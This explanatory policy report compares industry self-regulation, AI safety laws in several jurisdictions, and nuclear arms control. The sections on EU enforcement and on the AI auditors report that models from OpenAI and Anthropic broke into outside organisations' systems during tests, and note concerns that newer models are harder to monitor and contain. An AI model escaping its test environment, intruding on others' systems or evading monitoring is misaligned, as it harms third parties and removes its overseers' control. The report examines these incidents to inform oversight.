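A researcher who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company that makes and ships it. Nearly all of this work is harmless, but someone could try to order genetic material from a dangerous virus. In 2009 several leading manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to guard against this. Its members compare orders with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer is legitimate. If an order matches, an expert reviews it, and the company can ask for more information, refuse the order or alert the authorities.

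Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that skips it has an advantage. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Some other companies also screen, but at the end of 2025 neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had a general law requiring it. A non-member could therefore sell the same products without screening orders, subject to other laws on pathogens and exports. The consortium can exclude a careless company but can't stop it trading. Because a customer refused by one company can try another, covering 80 per cent of capacity gives much less than 80 per cent of the protection that full coverage would. Companies rarely publicise the orders they refuse, so it is hard to know how much harm screening has prevented.

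Governments have taken some steps towards requiring screening. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, starting in 2025, so sellers that refused stood to lose a large group of customers. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The UK's 2024 guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the European Union. Some leading manufacturers have supported compulsory screening, which would impose the same costs on competitors that now avoid them.

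### Why the nuclear operators did better

| | Cost of poor performance | Who checks | Regulator in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Shame before other chief executives, dearer insurance | INPO teams with staff from other utilities | NRC, which can fine a utility or close a plant |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Gentle pressure, expulsion in theory | The company itself | None that enforced the codes |
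| DNA synthesis | Exclusion from the consortium, loss of some customers | Mostly the company itself | None in most countries |
| Frontier Model Forum | None announced | No inspections announced | None |

The nuclear and chemical industries each had a shared reputation, so that can't explain the difference between them. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to organise, but a company can benefit from the group's better name without doing its part. INPO could penalise companies that did this. It also had fewer companies to deal with, and they had less reason to hide things from one another. Most utilities at the time had a local monopoly, so a utility didn't lose customers by teaching another how to avoid a shutdown. Chemical companies competed, and King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

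*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later Tuck School of Business article on King's research, gives a similar list. Effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and they have a clear and impartial way to judge compliance. For INPO, the NRC provided both the threat of regulation and a second assessment of compliance. The NRC's own inspections also made INPO's secrecy easier to defend, because the public did not depend on INPO alone.

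### Could AI companies build something like INPO?

AI developers have had an industry body for safety, the Frontier Model Forum, since July 2023. All six members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). A year later, the forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to improve their safeguards.

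This resembles INPO's system for warning other plants about a fault, which was probably one of the most useful things INPO did. But sharing is voluntary and confidential, so outsiders can't tell what a company has held back. Unlike INPO, the Forum does not grade its members. xAI and the Chinese developers do not belong to the Forum, although it plans to try sharing information with non-members.

In 2026 three of the members proposed something more ambitious. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 15 September that the companies were exploring a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers. The news site The Information reported more details nine days later. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies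 hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The reports did not describe how it would enforce any of this.

FINRA is a private organisation, but US law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to join it. It can fine them or expel them from the business, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Stan reports that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without that oversight, the authority would be structured like FINRA but have roughly the powers of Responsible Care.

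Some commentators prefer to keep the government at a distance. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setters and auditors instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the White House Accord as a largely positive step towards self-regulation that leaves some questions open. Political control is a fair worry, since a president could use a regulator to favour some companies. But the regulator that backed up INPO was an independent commission, so a government can support an industry body with a regulator that the White House doesn't run. The chemical industry's experience also suggests that independent auditors may achieve little if companies face no consequences for doing badly.

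AI companies are hostages of each other to some extent, because one company's model could cause a disaster that led governments to restrict all of them. They are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, as the utilities' did. Unlike the utilities, though, they compete for the same customers, and a company might gain from a rival's disgrace if the public blamed only the rival. Expulsion from the new body would also do a developer little harm unless insurers, large customers or governments refused to deal with companies outside it. A government could, for example, buy AI only from certified developers, following the example of the American rule on buying DNA.

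What the auditors measure will also matter. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported in early December that the six companies behind the Accord had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with board reviews to follow in January. An auditor could check whether a company has a procedure for stopping its models from breaking into other systems, or test whether the models still break into them. Responsible Care's auditors did something closer to checking procedures. Testing the models would require much deeper access and someone with the power to act on a bad result.

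## Are governments turning AI promises into law?

By December 2026, laws in force in the European Union and California allowed authorities to punish frontier developers for breaking safety rules. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US Congress had passed nothing comparable. None of these laws requires developers to slow down, and no authority seems to have fined a developer under them yet.

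### What the law requires

| Law | What the largest developers must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test their most capable models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since 1 January 2026 |
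| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | From 1 January 2027 |
| China's generative AI rules | Carry out a security assessment and register algorithms before offering the public a service that could sway opinion | Since August 2023 |

The EU's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework for such models and submit it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Mistral also signed, so it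 must submit a framework for any model with systemic risk, even though it never published the one it promised in Seoul. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

The AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, and finally order the company to reduce the risk or take the model off the market, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that a company based anywhere can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

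Unlike the Seoul commitments, California's law legally requires large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to follow their own safety frameworks. Each developer still decides what to put in its framework and can abandon a promise by rewriting it first. But if it makes a major change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The state fines are small for large AI companies. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York has the same limit for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, whereas the EU could fine it $1.5 billion. The state laws will probably do more by forcing companies to disclose information, since a company that violates its safety framework or fails to report an incident could also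 be damaged in court or in the press. Illinois went further than the other states by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for any state law.

Since 2023, China has required companies to assess chatbots before offering them to the public, but the standards mostly concern political content, discrimination and privacy. The rules exempt developers that offer no service to the public in mainland China, so they hardly affect companies' internal research on more powerful models. A national framework published in 2025 discusses loss of control and the use of AI to help with weapons of mass destruction, but it is guidance without penalties. The Chinese government already has the authority to block a chatbot's release, so it could add tests for dangerous capabilities more easily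 than a country that has no check before release.

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit but still has no law on frontier AI. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, and it won the election. In December 2026, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a British bill. A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Waiting for other countries avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but it makes Labour's promise depend on foreign governments.

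### Has anyone enforced these laws?

The EU has gone furthest. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The demand came a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

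Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about those incidents. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. It asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

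The next step would be a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could begin in December or January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

An investigation might fail because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers therefore think the incidents fall outside it. The Commission could respond that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, so a serious escape could be evidence that the developer assessed those risks poorly. It could also argue that one of the two OpenAI models involved was already on the market, which makes the exemption a weaker defence for that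 model than for the unreleased prototype. No court has ruled on either argument.

The AI Office is also small. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The European Commission has adopted rules that let it bring in independent experts for evaluations, which may help. But in an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company uses.

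So far the law has mainly led companies to disclose information. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, and the companies then had to answer questions they might otherwise have ignored. There is no public evidence yet that the Act has changed how either company trains or contains its models.

California's law has had one public test. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this and said the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. California's attorney general seems to have taken no public action. The dispute shows a weakness in a law that enforces a company's own rules, because violations are harder to prove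 when the company writes those rules vaguely.

### Congress, the White House and the states

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government, a modest but binding rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

His allies in Congress then tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* described a Senate committee's plan to deny federal broadband money to states that regulated AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban.

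The administration tried another route in December 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, Pillsbury (2026) notes, but that law concerns discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophic risk.

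Anthropic's Mythos Preview model changed the debate in April 2026. It found thousands of previously unknown flaws across major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, but that their position then shifted remarkably. In June, the president ordered a voluntary review framework that lets developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before it goes to selected partners. The order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

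The administration has had more control in practice than the order suggests. It used export controls to interrupt access to Anthropic's models, and it made OpenAI delay one of its models. A company facing such pressure may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review, but the government can also apply that pressure unevenly or stop applying it.

Congress has meanwhile moved from overriding state laws towards adding to them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought those laws could include all three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock called the draft the best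 federal framework yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation explained that the bill would have overridden only new state laws on certain subjects, such as outside audits and incident reports. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws.

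By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and there were two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
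| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Meeting government safety standards |
| Limits on pace | None | None | Regulators may limit how fast capabilities grow |

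The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let the government impose pacing. The Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could limit a company's progress or the resources it uses, and could require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties.

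Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Bills expire when a Congress ends, in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce their proposals again. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act as early as June 2027, most of it would not apply until December 2028, whereas Amodei warned in September 2026 of dangers 6 to 12 months away.

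A regulator also needs people who can test models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to pass federal tests would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry them out. It suggests that with about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private testers. The SAFE AI Act would have the government run the tests, while the other two bills would use private testers.

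Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law a few days before the SAFE AI draft appeared:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier developer.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The government and industry pace the frontier as a whole.

The draft covers much of the same ground. The bill's sponsors had published an outline eleven days before his essay, so the overlap doesn't show that Anthropic wrote the agenda. Still, Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and a waiting period, so a law based on these principles would require more change from its rivals than from Anthropic.

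### The case for waiting

Amodei once argued against detailed rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required disclosure, hoping the evidence would help legislators write better rules later. By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for those rules, and he wanted the government to be able to block models much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

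The EU's experience partly supports the argument. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. They then exempted testing before release, apparently without foreseeing that a model could attack outsiders during a test. But if the EU had waited for the dangers to become clear, it would not have had the law that let it question OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks of those incidents.

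Some supporters of regulation want laws that set the required outcome and leave the method to others. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI, endorsed the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He argued that fixed rules will not work because AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with", and favored having private verifiers compete under government supervision. That approach would make the rules easier to update, but it could also encourage verifiers to win customers by being lenient, so the government would have to inspect them too.

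Some people also fear that regulation protects the leading companies. Lawyers, audits and tests cost a small company a larger share of its revenue, and a licence that takes months to get could keep a new competitor out of the market. The state laws reduce this problem by putting their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. But a small company can also build a dangerous model. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill aimed at the most expensive models. He said the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Rules based on what a model can do would avoid both problems, provided someone can test a small developer's model cheaply.

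### Is it true that governments will not act?

People who think governments won't act can point to SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed it despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Newsom vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of that fight. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law lowered the limit to $1 million.

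Companies have also put large sums into politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws on AI and prefers a single national framework, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. In their newsletter, Hashim and colleagues say they expect spending on the 2028 election to be far larger.

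Fear of falling behind has slowed the EU as well. It postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It did not postpone its rules for frontier models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Commission had not decided whether to regulate further, because doing so could be costly if other countries did not follow. Governments here face the same collective action problem as companies.

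But some governments have acted since 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after his veto. New York and Illinois passed their laws while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI, and the industry's push for a ten-year ban on state laws won one vote in the Senate. The laws that survived were mostly the ones that burdened companies least, which resembles the record of voluntary promises.

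Voters seem to want more regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. A poll for Transformer in late 2026 found that voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys reported by the Financial Times and summarised by Uuk. The election result is weaker evidence of demand for frontier safety laws, because someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills. Public concern may also fail to produce laws. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed to act on social media despite years of public concern.

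The incidents of 2026 probably did more than the polls to prompt government action. Mythos Preview came before the administration's change of position, and the July break-ins came before most of the federal proposals that would let the government block a model. Legislators might lose interest if there are no new incidents, but the bills they have drafted would make it easier to act quickly after another one.

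Some campaigners have gone to court instead. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. Three of these companies and SpaceX's AI division already faced the antitrust suit that accuses them of agreeing to slow down. A judge may hesitate to stop a whole industry under a general consumer law while Congress is considering laws specific to AI. But if the case gets far enough, it could force the companies to hand over internal documents about the risks.

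The new Congress cannot easily pass a federal law without President Trump's support, because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. He has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", according to a Politico report that Uuk summarises, and his June order ruled out mandatory licences. But he has also signed the White House Accord, and his officials have held back models they considered dangerous. A bill that wrote those powers into law might appeal to him more than one that created an independent regulator, but an independent regulator would be harder for him or a later president to shut down.

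## How far did states succeed in controlling nuclear weapons?

A national law cannot bind a foreign rival, so controlling a dangerous technology that several countries can build takes agreement between governments that may distrust one another. Governments have worked on this problem longest with nuclear weapons. They have kept the number of nuclear-armed countries far below most early predictions, and the United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads. But their first attempt failed completely, and by December 2026 no treaty limited the two largest arsenals.

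### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, probably about ten. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step in making nuclear material, from uranium mines to reactors. Its inspectors would look for secret work elsewhere. The UN would punish violators, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

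Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. They would work out inspections afterwards, and the veto would stay.

The order mattered because each proposal put most of the risk on the other side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would let in foreign inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Two governments that preferred a world without the bomb might still have refused to go first, as in an assurance game. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further in the Security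 Council.

Historians still disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. It grew out of a report by a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who wanted international control. But Baruch added the punishments that no country could veto, even though Dean Acheson, the official who had overseen the report, objected. The United States also exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll within weeks of making the offer, and President Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm.

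Stalin was probably no more willing. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist, argues in the magazine Asterisk that neither leader saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. He quotes Gromyko, who judged four decades later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". A fairer sequence might therefore have failed too. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one within months of that estimate.

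### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. President Kennedy had warned the year before that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Neither superpower wanted that, so from 1965 they negotiated to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, while still building up their own arsenals. They agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, and it came into force in 1970.

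The treaty gives its members unequal rights. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, but they promise not to help others get them. All the other members promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

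The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, which it calls safeguards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains how they work. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance to make sure that nobody diverts material to weapons. To find secret sites, the agency analyses its own information and relies on tips from national intelligence services, which have spies and satellites.

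The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, as enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that amount within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon. That gives other countries some time to react before the violator has a bomb.

For its first two decades the system had a large gap, because inspectors concentrated on declared sites. Iraq, a treaty member, ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared facilities, and the world learned how far the programme had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access to suspect sites. The protocol is voluntary, and Robichaud counted 140 states that had brought it into force.

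Baker found no known major failure of inspections under the Additional Protocol. Earlier inspections repeatedly missed secret facilities, though in every case the country abandoned its programme, or others discovered it, before the country had a weapon. This record is encouraging, but it can't show that nobody has cheated successfully, because a perfectly hidden programme would not appear in it.

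### Suppliers, allies and sanctions

India refused to join the treaty because it considered the terms discriminatory, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The CIA soon listed ten more countries that might follow.

Countries that exported nuclear technology then tightened their rules. They drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only to buyers that accepted IAEA safeguards on them. Exporters also formed the London Club, now the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on voluntary guidelines for the most sensitive sales, and its members wrote these into national law. These controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but not impossible. A smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, the leading figure in Pakistan's weapons programme, later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North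 Korea.

The superpowers also pressured their allies. The United States offered to defend countries in Europe and Asia that gave up on building a bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. South Korea started a secret programme in the early 1970s and dropped it after Washington made clear that the alliance was at stake. Taiwan joined the NPT but still worked towards a bomb until the United States forced it to stop in 1988.

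Countries that persisted risked sanctions or an attack. The UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud notes that sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments, but thinks the prospect of them has deterred others from starting a weapons program.

### Why are there nine nuclear states instead of 25?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. That is six fewer than the low end of Kennedy's range. South Africa built six bombs and decided in 1989 to dismantle them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

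Kennedy based his warning on a study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did, but Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden did not. The forecast's main error was the prediction that many more countries would follow these eight likeliest candidates as bombs became cheaper.

The treaty may deserve less credit for these numbers than it seems to, because countries that did not want a bomb had little reason to refuse to sign. Sweden had studied nuclear weapons since the 1940s, but by the time it signed it had largely given up the idea, partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. Germany and Japan had less need for a bomb because they had American protection. On this view, the treaty mostly recorded decisions that governments had made for other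 reasons.

No rival explanation is enough by itself either. Alliances don't explain why Britain and France, both American allies, built bombs, or why Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, didn't. Cost can't explain the pattern, because Pakistan and North Korea built bombs even though they were poor, and most of the countries that abstained were rich. Lack of interest is a good explanation for many small states, but about a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on, and most of them stopped.

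*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, found that NPT members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after trying to correct for the fact that countries uninterested in them are more likely to join. Statistics on so few cases can't settle the question, but there is a plausible reason for the effect. A country that might want a bomb only because its neighbour was building one has less reason to seek it if inspectors visit the neighbour. Argentina and Brazil had no American nuclear guarantee like Germany's, and both had stayed out of the NPT and run rival nuclear programmes. In 1991 they agreed to let a joint agency inspect each other's facilities, and both joined the NPT later in the decade.

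The treaty probably worked best alongside the other pressures. Alliances reduced the benefit of having a bomb, export controls made one harder to build, and sanctions penalized countries that tried. Inspections let governments show that they were not building weapons, and gave others legal grounds to act against a country that was.

### Limits between the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union found it much harder to limit themselves. In 1958 they and Britain stopped nuclear tests without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States considered itself free to resume, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

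In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Some messages between the leaders took hours to arrive during the crisis, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". This agreement was easy to reach because neither side gave up any weapons and each gained from it even if the other behaved badly in other ways.

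A ban on nuclear tests was harder to negotiate because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections each would allow to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or an underground explosion. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, so it required no on-site inspections. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground.

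A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests but has never come into force, because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Its monitoring network operates anyway. Baker describes about 300 stations that pick up the sound and shock waves from an explosion and the particles it releases. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017.

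From 1972, satellites made it possible to limit missiles too. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a five-year freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day, restricted defences against such missiles, because each side would build more missiles if it feared that the other could shoot them down. Both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the other was counting. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government denied the violation for years but admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down.

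Satellites could show how many missile silos each side had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Both sides stayed within the SALT limits while putting several warheads on each missile, and the Soviet stockpile more than doubled between 1972 and 1986.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and stayed permanently outside one missile plant in each country. American negotiators had earlier demanded the right to inspect almost any site. They scaled this demand back when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev showed he was willing to accept it, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in the United States.

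The two countries then applied similar inspections to their long-range weapons, in the START treaty of 1991 and New START in 2010.

| Agreement | What it limited | Main means of checking | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Tests above ground and under water | Sensors outside the other country | In force |
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Long-range missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
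| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | Satellites | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | Satellites and on-site inspection | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I (1991) | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Satellites and on-site inspection | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Satellites and on-site inspection | Expired in February 2026 |

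The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and about 12,200 in early 2025, a fall of more than four-fifths. The 2025 figure includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Treaties account for only part of the decline. The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for having so many weapons, and in 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range ones without a treaty. No treaty has let inspectors check that the other side dismantled its warheads.

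### How the limits came apart

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an agreement on deeper cuts that had never come into force. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, also citing China's many missiles of the same range, which the treaty did not cover. American intelligence had detected the Russian missile years earlier, but the United States found no way to make Russia give it up.

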